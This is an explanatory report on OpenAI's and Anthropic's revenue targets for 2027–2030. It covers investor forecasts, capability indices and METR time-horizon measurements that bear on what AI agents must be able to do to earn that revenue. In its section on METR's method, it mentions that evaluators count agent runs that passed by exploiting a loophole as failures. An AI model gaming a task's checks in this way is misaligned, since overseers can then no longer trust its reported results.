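# What AI systems must be able to do for AI lab revenue targets of 2027 to 2030 to be met

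## How much revenue do the AI labs aim for by 2030, and who pays it?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot with more than a billion weekly users. Anthropic makes Claude, which it sells mostly to businesses. People in the field call such companies frontier labs because their models are among the most capable available. Google and Meta train similarly capable models but earn most of their money from other businesses, so revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic shows most clearly what customers will pay for AI itself.

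The AI labs' sales are still small next to their plans. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025, and OpenAI expects about $36 billion for 2026. OpenAI has shown investors a path to about $350 billion a year in 2030, and Anthropic projects $190 billion to $200 billion as early as 2028. Some bank analysts project even more. Customers will pay that much only for work worth at least as much to them, so the labs can reach these figures only if their AI systems can do work of that value by then.

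### How a frontier lab earns money

The simplest product is a subscription, in which a person or an employer pays a fixed monthly fee (a common ChatGPT plan costs $20) to use the chatbot as much as the plan allows. Most users pay nothing. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

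The other large product is metered use, in which a customer's own software sends text to the model and gets text back, and the lab charges by the quantity. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by use and only $789 million from subscriptions. The company expects metered use to remain "the substantial majority". A metered customer who gives the model ten times as much work pays ten times as much, while a subscriber pays the same fee, at least until the plan's limit. Metered revenue can therefore climb very fast once models can take on longer jobs, and it can also drop fast if customers find something cheaper.

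Labs also sell through cloud companies, which rent out computing power. A business with an Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account can buy Claude through that account; the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. This channel brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Reuters calculated that the partners kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. Their share may have grown since then. Fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about a third of the roughly $7.8 billion in cloud sales, though those fees also went to partners other than the cloud companies.

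### Why the labs' run rates do not compare

Fast-growing companies often quote a run rate, also called annualized revenue. This is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often one month's sales times twelve. It is useful for a company that doubles in size every few months, because last year's total is badly out of date. But a run rate is a projection, and each company chooses how to calculate it. OpenAI adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent metered use, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

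In late September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, put it at just under $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* relayed the explanation that some of OpenAI's investors had tried to restate its number using Anthropic's method. Anthropic counts the sales that cloud partners make on its behalf, while OpenAI leaves such sales out. Similarly, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure, which CNBC had as $68 billion, counted gross revenue from partnerships, as AFP reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

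*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) gives a second account. It cites a report by The Information that one unnamed investor produced the estimate after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. The investor may have applied that growth to the August run rate, which newspapers had put above $40 billion, since $40 billion plus 70% is $68 billion. But the August figure included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. With 70% growth, a run rate of $50 billion at the end of September would mean about $29 billion at the end of June. That is close to the $27 billion a year implied by OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, so the lower figure looks like the right one.

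The same difference in accounting makes the two companies' sales hard to compare. Anthropic reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion. Excluding everything Anthropic sold through cloud partners, at the 48% share, would leave it with about $8.8 billion, less than OpenAI. Excluding only the partners' fees would leave it with roughly $14 billion to $16 billion, still well ahead. The second correction seems fairer, since Anthropic receives most of the money from those sales, but neither makes the two companies' figures fully comparable. The labs presumably use the same accounting in their targets for 2028 and 2030, which would make each dollar of Anthropic's target slightly easier to reach than a dollar of OpenAI's.

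### What customers have paid so far

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must submit to the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, roughly twelve times its 2024 revenue, and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

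The quarters give a better sense of the pace. Anthropic earned about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. So growth was more than 140% in one quarter and 47% in the next. (The $104 billion net loss that made headlines is mostly an accounting effect: as Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the book value of notes that convert into its shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the third-quarter operating loss as $567 million.)

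If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. The growth calculations below use this cautious figure as their base. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*, sources told Reuters earlier in the year that Anthropic's run rate would reach $100 billion by the end of December. If it does, the full-year total will be higher.

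OpenAI is private, so the public learns its figures through investors and newspapers. It had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and in mid-2025 hoped for more than $12 billion that year, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $10 billion, up nearly half from the second quarter, and its operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding stock-based pay, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* in the Wall Street Journal.

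### What the companies have told investors

Anthropic's figure comes from *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026), which cites two people familiar with the company's finances. At the time, bankers were valuing Anthropic's shares using forecasts two years out, further ahead than usual, because its current profits were of little use for setting a price. To get from $50 billion in 2026 to the target, Anthropic has to nearly double its revenue in both 2027 and 2028.

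An OpenAI presentation from July 2026, which the Financial Times saw in September, projected revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* both reported these figures (the $354 billion in Bloomberg's title is in Singapore dollars). OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The presentation's revenue for 2026 through 2030 totals $840 billion. Constant growth of 77% a year would also take annual revenue from $36 billion to $350 billion, but the five-year total would be only about $760 billion, so OpenAI must expect its fastest growth early.

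In December 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI expects revenue to triple in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors the same forecast, but Dina's outlet had not verified it. OpenAI has not confirmed the number.

| Company | Year | Revenue target | Yearly growth needed | Source |
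|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (forecast of April 2025, since superseded) | 2029 | $125 billion or more | Just over 100%, from $3.7 billion in 2024 | Battelle |
| OpenAI (unverified) | 2027 | About $105 billion | 200%, from $35 billion in 2026 | Dina |
| Anthropic | 2028 | $190–200 billion | 95–100%, from about $50 billion in 2026 | Wang |
| OpenAI | 2030 | About $350 billion | 77%, from $36 billion in 2026 | Bloomberg |

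OpenAI has raised its revenue targets sharply in a short time. In April 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect at least $125 billion in 2029 (the exact figure was $129 billion). Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called this "fantasy" because it meant doubling revenue every year for five years. So far he has been wrong about the pace. Growing at a constant rate from $12 billion in 2025 to $129 billion in 2029 would have required about $22 billion in 2026, and OpenAI is on course for around $35 billion.

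The new plan sets a higher target for the same year. If the $105 billion for 2027 belongs with the figures in the July presentation, revenue for 2028 and 2029 must total about $349 billion, and 2029, the larger of the two, must exceed $175 billion.

In October, OpenAI told prospective investors that its run rate would reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. At the end of November the run rate was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed much of the shortfall on the lackluster debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. To earn the $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI has to average more than twice its November run rate over the whole year.

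Anthropic's growth also slowed over the summer. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the weaker third quarter to Claude models that users disliked and to a strong rival from OpenAI, although he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. He expects growth to pick up again. These are only two episodes, and the explanations come from outsiders or unnamed insiders. Still, they suggest that customers respond within months to how good the newest model is, which would make revenue more sensitive to capability than a five-year plan implies.

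Doubling revenue in a year takes about 19% growth each quarter. Anthropic grew 47% in its slow quarter, so it could slow much more and still reach its 2028 target, but it is unclear where the slowing will stop. OpenAI needs only about 15% growth a quarter to reach $350 billion in 2030, but it needs 32% a quarter to triple in 2027, and its revenue was roughly flat in October and November.

### What analysts forecast

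Analysts at banks and brokerages also publish forecasts, and those for Anthropic are well above the company's own target. They cover Anthropic because it sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest offering on record. Goldman Sachs expects revenue of about $685 billion in 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, which cites Bloomberg. Goldman helped lead the share sale, so it had a commercial interest in the sale going well. New Street Research, a brokerage, began covering Anthropic two days before the listing, advising investors to buy the shares and forecasting revenue of $505 billion, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*.

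| Forecaster | Anthropic's revenue in 2030 | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Yearly growth needed from about $50 billion in 2026 | Yearly growth needed after 2028 if Anthropic meets its own target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | About $685 billion | 149 | 92% | 87% | Stanciuc |
| New Street Research | $505 billion | 110 | 78% | 61% | CNA |

The last growth column starts from $195 billion, the midpoint of Anthropic's 2028 range. Companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger, but to reach Goldman's number, Anthropic would have to grow almost as fast at $200 billion or $300 billion of sales as at $50 billion. New Street allows for some slowing, and its 2026 estimate of $53 billion is modest because it implies fourth-quarter sales only about 17% above the third quarter's.

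Other analysts think the whole exercise is mistaken. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of what the share sale implied. An analyst could accept a forecast of $500 billion in sales and still doubt that computing costs will leave much profit. Goldman's own analysts do not expect Anthropic to generate free cash, the money left after running costs and investments, until 2030.

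### Who pays

Businesses pay most of the AI labs' revenue, and their share is growing. OpenAI began as a consumer company, and in late 2024 it told Bloomberg that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. In November 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said that the business side had doubled in the third quarter and brought in more than half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, has reached a run rate of $3 billion.

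Consumer subscriptions alone could not meet OpenAI's target. At $20 a month, it would take about 1.46 billion subscribers to bring in $350 billion a year, which is more than the number of people who now use ChatGPT each week, including free users. Advertising and more expensive plans could fill some of the gap, but most of the money has to come from employers who pay for work. Goldman's analysts likewise expect Anthropic to receive $586 billion from business customers in 2030 and about $100 billion from everyone else.

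Anthropic is already most of the way to that mix. PitchBook (2026) put the business share of its revenue at 80% in mid-2026. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the twelve months to September 2026, and together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers made up the rest. On average, a large customer paid around $2.2 million over the year and a small one about $230, roughly the price of a year's subscription.

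The number of large customers rose from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic also reported a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. That rate cannot last and partly reflects how little those customers spent at the start, but it does show that companies that try the product tend to buy more of it.

Neither company has published a full breakdown of how much of this revenue comes from programming. The best public clue is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that writes and edits software on its own. It had a run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026, when the company's total was $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That is about 18%. The true share from coding is surely higher, because many other companies pay Anthropic for metered use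 of Claude in their own programming tools, and that revenue isn't counted under Claude Code. Outsiders can only guess how much higher.

A few customers provide a large share of Anthropic's revenue. Two of them accounted for 12% each in 2025, according to prospectus figures reported in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10%, but the five largest made up about a quarter of revenue, or roughly $8 billion. In the third quarter their share was 21%. Anthropic has not named them. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, while much of Anthropic's own spending on computing is fixed for years ahead.

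At the present average of $2.2 million a year, reaching Goldman's figure of $586 billion from business customers would take about 270,000 large customers, more than twenty times as many as Anthropic has. If the number of large customers stayed the same, each would have to spend about $49 million a year. Only around 250 customers now spend $10 million or more.

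## What would AI systems have to do to earn that much?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what its models must be able to do by 2028 or 2030 to meet its revenue targets, so investors have to infer the capabilities from the revenue figures. One method is to estimate what customers would be buying for that much money. Another is to extrapolate from how revenue has risen as models improved, which makes the targets look much easier to reach than the first method does.

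### How many subscriptions would it take?

The best-known AI product is an assistant, which helps a person do their own work. Labs sell it by the seat, which is one person's paid subscription. OpenAI's Pro plan for ChatGPT costs $200 a month, ten times the price of the common plan, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT likely to have 220 mn paying subscribers every week by 2030* (2025). At $2,400 a year per seat, a lab that sold only Pro seats would need about 83 million of them to take in $200 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's target for 2028.

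There are too few programmers to meet Anthropic's target, even though they are the obvious buyers of an expensive plan. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* puts the number of professional developers worldwide at 20.8 million in 2025. *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* (Bilic Arar, 2025) reports a count of 36.5 million at the start of that year by the research firm SlashData, which evidently defines "professional" differently. Adding amateurs brings SlashData's total to 48.4 million, according to its *Global Developer Population* (2025). If all 36.5 million professionals bought the $200 plan, they would pay about $88 billion a year, less than half of the target.

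| Yearly revenue | Seats needed at $200 a month | Yearly spending per professional developer if developers paid for everything |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion (about Anthropic's target for 2028) | 83 million | $5,500 to $9,600 |
| $350 billion (OpenAI's target for 2030) | 146 million | $9,600 to $16,800 |
| $685 billion (Goldman Sachs's forecast for Anthropic in 2030) | 285 million | $18,800 to $32,900 |

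The labs can find that many subscribers outside programming, but not at that price. ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying customers already exceed the 83 million seats. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, including advertising and metered use, works out at only about $33 a month for each of them.

In late 2025 OpenAI expected to have at least 220 million paying subscribers by 2030. To bring in $350 billion a year, 220 million subscribers would have to pay an average of $133 a month, four times as much as now. Consumers are unlikely to pay that much, and in February 2026 ChatGPT had only 9 million paying business users, compared with more than 50 million paying consumers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

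Microsoft's sales are another guide to how many seats employers will buy. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and Outlook, had over 30 million paid seats by the end of June 2026, twice the number in January, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft tops earnings estimates as Azure, AI drive growth* (2026). GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, had 4.7 million subscribers at the start of the year, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft says MS 365 Copilot is now a daily habit* (2026). Both businesses are large and growing fast, but together they are still far short of 146 million seats, let alone at $200 each.

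### Selling finished work

An assistant that drafts emails or suggests code is useful only while someone is asking it for things, so a company buys at most one license per employee. Agents that finish tasks by themselves aren't limited this way, because an employee can start ten of them before going home and the company then pays for ten jobs.

There are two obvious ways to charge for this. With metered pricing, the customer pays whether or not the job comes out right. With pricing by result, the customer pays only for finished work, such as each customer complaint the agent resolves, and the seller bears the cost of failures. Because someone pays for failures in either case, the success rate at which an agent pays for itself is important later in this report.

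Microsoft, which offers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its products, is already moving toward charging by use as well as per user. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in the spring that each of its per-user businesses "will become a per-user and usage business", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is more about getting intense* (2026). GitHub Copilot had made the switch by then. In the quarter to September, the number of Copilot customers paying by use rose more than 75%, and use of GitHub's agent features more than doubled, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Microsoft gave no dollar amounts for either, so both may have grown from a small base.

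Nadella also made the sales pitch that spending on agents is "tied directly to the value these agents deliver", but a metered bill depends on how much computing the agent uses. An agent that makes no progress for an hour can cost as much as one that does the job. The Decoder sensibly points out that once a midsize company's AI bill matches the cost of several employees, its managers will want proof that the money is well spent. That proof is hard to get because a company can see one worker finish a task faster much more easily than it can see the effect on its overall results.

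### Is the market worth $40 trillion?

Anthropic's share prospectus extends the idea of selling work to all knowledge work. Anthropic wrote in the amended filing that the work of knowledge workers "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025", as quoted in Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). That is about a third of the world economy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026).

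Companies that sell shares often give a total addressable market, the yearly revenue they would earn if they made every possible sale. Anthropic did not use the term, but newspapers read the $40 trillion that way. The Wall Street Journal article *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, carried by Hindustan Times, compares it with earlier examples. The data company Snowflake multiplied the number of possible customers by what each could spend. Airbnb and Uber used a broader measure, counting all spending on the activity they served, including money that went to others. Anthropic's measure was broader still, counting the value of work that AI might one day help with or do.

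This makes it a poor guide to sales. Nobody has set aside $40 trillion for AI. The value already goes to the people who do the work and the firms that employ them, and a firm will buy an agent only if it costs less than it adds. Anthropic describes its "near-term opportunity" as making those workers more productive, so its income would have to come out of the extra value, and its customers would keep a share that depends on competition. In *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, Nolan (2026) reports that Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Fortune that companies may turn to cheaper models built for their own industry.

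Anthropic also gives no date by which it expects to win any part of the $40 trillion. In August the Wall Street Journal had reported that the company would claim more than $30 trillion, so the figure rose by about a third in two months, presumably without a similar rise in the value of office work. Anthropic's figure covers the whole world, whose annual output was about $118 trillion. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, therefore overstated the problem when he called the $30 trillion absurd because the entire US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year.

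Anthropic also cites the research firm IDC's estimate that AI investment will have an economic impact of $22.5 trillion. That is a cumulative total of effects across the economy through 2031, not annual revenue. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the market figure as something like a mission statement and to build their own forecasts from Anthropic's contracts and products.

Dividing a revenue target by $40 trillion does not show how much human work AI would be doing, because nobody knows how much less the same work would cost from an agent than from a worker. The resulting percentage is tiny, which makes any target look modest.

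### How revenue has risen with capability

The other way to estimate how capable models must be to meet a revenue target is to look at how much revenue better models have brought in so far. This requires a single measure of capability, and the most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organization Epoch AI introduced it in October 2025 because the best models had begun to score near the maximum on individual tests, so no single test could distinguish them. The index combines at least four test scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen tests.

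On this scale, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores about 137, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scores about 145. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, compared this index with revenue in August 2026. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. As a formula:

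future revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals about $68 billion a year. Reaching $200 billion a year would take 2.94 times as much revenue, which by this formula requires a gain of about 7 points. That is less than the gap between o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and would take about six months at the recent rate of progress. Reaching $350 billion a year would require 11 points, and $685 billion would require 15 points, or about a year of progress.

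If that held, Anthropic would pass its 2028 target in 2027. Its revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but AI Futures thinks this will slow soon and assumes revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year. If models keep gaining 15 points a year, as the group also assumes, a tenfold rise in revenue would then take a gain of 18 to 21 points.

| Revenue pace to reach from $68 billion | Points needed at the past rate | Points needed if revenue grows five to seven times a year |
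|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 7 | 8 to 10 |
| $350 billion | 11 | 13 to 15 |
| $685 billion | 15 | 18 to 22 |

Anthropic has already slowed more than that. Its 47% growth in the third quarter would be 4.6-fold over a year.

AI Futures based its formula on the revenue of the leading developer of AI models, so the formula doesn't cover Nvidia, which sells the chips, or describe the industry as a whole. The tenfold figure also fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue will have grown a little under tenfold from 2024 to 2026, while the index rose by about 28 points, so a tenfold increase took almost twice as many points for OpenAI. The same models were available to everyone in those two years, so much of the difference between the labs must come from things the index doesn't measure, such as who sold to programmers first.

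Even the slower relation would take OpenAI to $350 billion in 2028, two years ahead of its target. The labs' targets therefore imply that the relation will weaken a great deal or that progress will slow. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, Anthropic's target implies revenue growing tenfold for about every 47 points, and OpenAI's implies the same growth for every 57. The labs may simply be cautious. In late 2025 Anthropic planned for $15.2 billion of revenue in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), and it sold more than that in the third quarter alone.

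### Why the relation could break

Revenue and test scores have both risen quickly since 2023, and any two quantities that do so will fit a formula like this one, so the fit doesn't show how much of the revenue came from better scores. AI Futures says revenue also depends on the share of computing power that a lab uses to serve customers instead of training new models, and on the profit margin on that service. A lab could raise its revenue for a while by changing either, without improving its models.

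The AI Futures Project uses its revenue forecast to estimate when AI will be able to replace programmers, but it gives more weight to measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers' work. One reader who commented on the forecast trusted the revenue method least, arguing that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. The reader gave no figures, but if that's true, revenue could keep rising for a while without the products being worth more.

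The labs can also run out of new customers. In early 2026, 88% of professional developers already used AI in some form, according to SlashData's *Progression of how developers engage with AI* (2026). That includes people who only ask a chatbot an occasional question, so many of them could still start paying, or pay much more. But the labs can't grow much further by introducing programmers to AI. They have to sell the same programmers AI that can do larger jobs, or find customers in other professions.

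Prices may fall, too. In October, Nadella said that a new GitHub product offered leading quality at up to 77% lower cost, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. A customer who saved the full 77% would have to buy more than four times as much work to spend as much as before. Agent use on GitHub doubled in one quarter, which suggests that this can happen. But Microsoft's revenue from open-source models, which anyone can run and many companies can offer, rose tenfold in a year, though from an unknown base. If several labs have models of about the same quality, competition could hold prices down however good the models get, and customers would receive most of the benefit.

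A better model also earns nothing until companies reorganize to use it, which can take years. For these reasons, the formula is more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast. If capability keeps rising at the recent rate, a lack of capability probably won't be what stops the labs from reaching $200 billion. But the gains may not be in the right kind of capability. A model could gain 7 points by answering harder science questions and still be unable to do a company's monthly accounts.

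### Five milestones

The rest of this report therefore uses five milestones, each a kind of work that a customer could hand over to an AI agent and pay for. An agent reaches a milestone only if it succeeds often enough for customers to keep buying.

| Milestone | What the customer hands over | Revenue figure that seems to need it |
|---|---|---|
| Day-long coding tasks handed over whole | A change to software that would take a skilled programmer about eight hours. The customer describes it once and checks the result, but doesn't have to steer or redo it | OpenAI's reported $105 billion for 2027 |
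| Software projects of several days or weeks | A complete feature or small product, including the planning and testing | Anthropic's $190–200 billion for 2028 |
| General office work across applications | Work that moves between email, spreadsheets, documents and company databases | Part of Anthropic's 2028 target; OpenAI's $350 billion for 2030 |
| Action without supervision | Tasks with real consequences, such as making payments or changing customer records, with nobody approving each step | OpenAI's $350 billion for 2030 |
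| Research that others pay for | A question without a known answer, such as which molecule might treat a disease | Analysts' forecasts of $505–685 billion for Anthropic in 2030 |

The pairings are judgments, and strength on one milestone can partly make up for weakness on another. For example, a lab whose AI did very well in office work could reach its revenue target with weaker coding agents.

The main constraint for 2027 is time. OpenAI would have to triple its revenue in a single year, and a year is too short for most companies to bring AI into departments that have never used it. The quickest way to raise revenue is to have AI do longer jobs for the programmers who are already customers and pay by use.

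By 2028 longer jobs of that kind may not be enough. Suppose half of all professional developers used Anthropic's models, which is a generous assumption given competition from OpenAI, Google and open-source models. If coding had to provide the whole $200 billion, those developers or their employers would have to spend about $11,000 to $19,000 per developer each year. An employer who pays that much will compare it with a salary and expect whole projects in return.

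This is still well short of what AI Futures calls an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading lab would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. One of the group's forecasters puts the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, assuming only technical difficulty slows development. Anthropic's target for 2028 probably doesn't depend on having one.

Most of the remaining money would have to come from office work, since there are far more office workers than programmers. There are signs that this has begun. About 40% of the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes from people in areas such as finance, sales and human resources, an OpenAI vice president said in TechRadar's *Why OpenAI’s enterprise push is only just getting started*. She was describing her own company's product, and the figure doesn't measure how well Codex does the work. Cabot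 Wealth, an investment publisher, reviewed the customer stories in Anthropic's prospectus and found those from software, cybersecurity and the life sciences impressive and the rest "anything but". A company selling shares picks its best examples, so weak ones suggest that AI has made less progress in the other fields.

Supervision also limits revenue, because if checking a day-long task takes a person an hour, that person can check only about eight a day, and the company has no reason to buy more, however cheap they are. OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, run all the time, watch a user's email and calendar, and act without a request. OpenAI includes them in the $20 plan. They can also pay for purchases, but the user has to confirm every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). This is a minor nuisance for consumers, but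 a company that wanted an agent to handle thousands of invoices would need to drop the confirmation for most of them.

Research has the weakest link to any particular target. Besides knowledge work, Anthropic's prospectus points to cybersecurity, a market worth about $302 billion this year, and the $2 trillion that drug companies spend. They pay for many things other than research, so only part of that money is within reach. Research matters most for the highest forecasts, because $685 billion is hard to reach from office software alone. Investors counting on less revenue may not need it. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, about what OpenAI plans for the same year. The share sale in November valued Anthropic at roughly $1.4 trillion, so its new shareholders are presumably counting on more.

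Anthropic also wants its models to do research on AI itself. thezvi reads the prospectus as making this the core of the business plan, with Anthropic warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The lab would use that research itself rather than sell it, so it doesn't count toward the fifth milestone, but it could help the lab reach the other four sooner.

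## How long a task can AI agents finish, and how fast is that growing?

The first two milestones, day-long coding tasks and software projects of several days or weeks, depend on how long a task an agent can finish. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's task horizon, which METR calls a time horizon, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it.

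METR estimates that the best model it tested in March 2026 could finish three-hour programming tasks 80% of the time. That length has been doubling every few months. If that continues, agents will finish week-long tasks at the same success rate between early 2027 and mid-2028. But METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. On the tasks that OpenAI and Google give agents internally, agents reach 80% success only on jobs of about 9 to 16 minutes.

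### How METR measures a task horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers collected software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take a person from one second to 16 hours. Each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria, so a program can grade the result.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. When it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

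METR then runs an agent six times on each task, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a loophole, which METR normally counts as failures.

The last step is to plot the agent's success against human time and fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI notes in *METR Time Horizons*, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. It can be written as:

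chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when t equals h divided by 4^(1/k).

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, about a fifth as long. If the curve held at very high success rates, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

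A horizon is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 always completes could already rely on it for those.

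An agent's time horizon describes how hard a task it can do, not how long it can work alone, as one of the method's main authors explains in a METR (2026) post on the measure's limitations. People often misread a two-hour horizon as two hours of independent work, but agents usually finish tasks within their ability several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour math problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work.

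### From minutes to hours in three years

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR revised these numbers twice in early 2026. In January, METR (2026) moved to a suite of 228 tasks that included more long tasks, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error of the old ones, but some moved a lot. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although neither model had changed.

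In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a statistical setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The first four rows of the table are from January, before the fix, and the last two are later. The corrected figure for Opus 4.5, which is in the January rows, could be as low as about 4 hours 16 minutes.

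The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends on the starting year. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. On the January 2026 tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put the doubling time at about four months.

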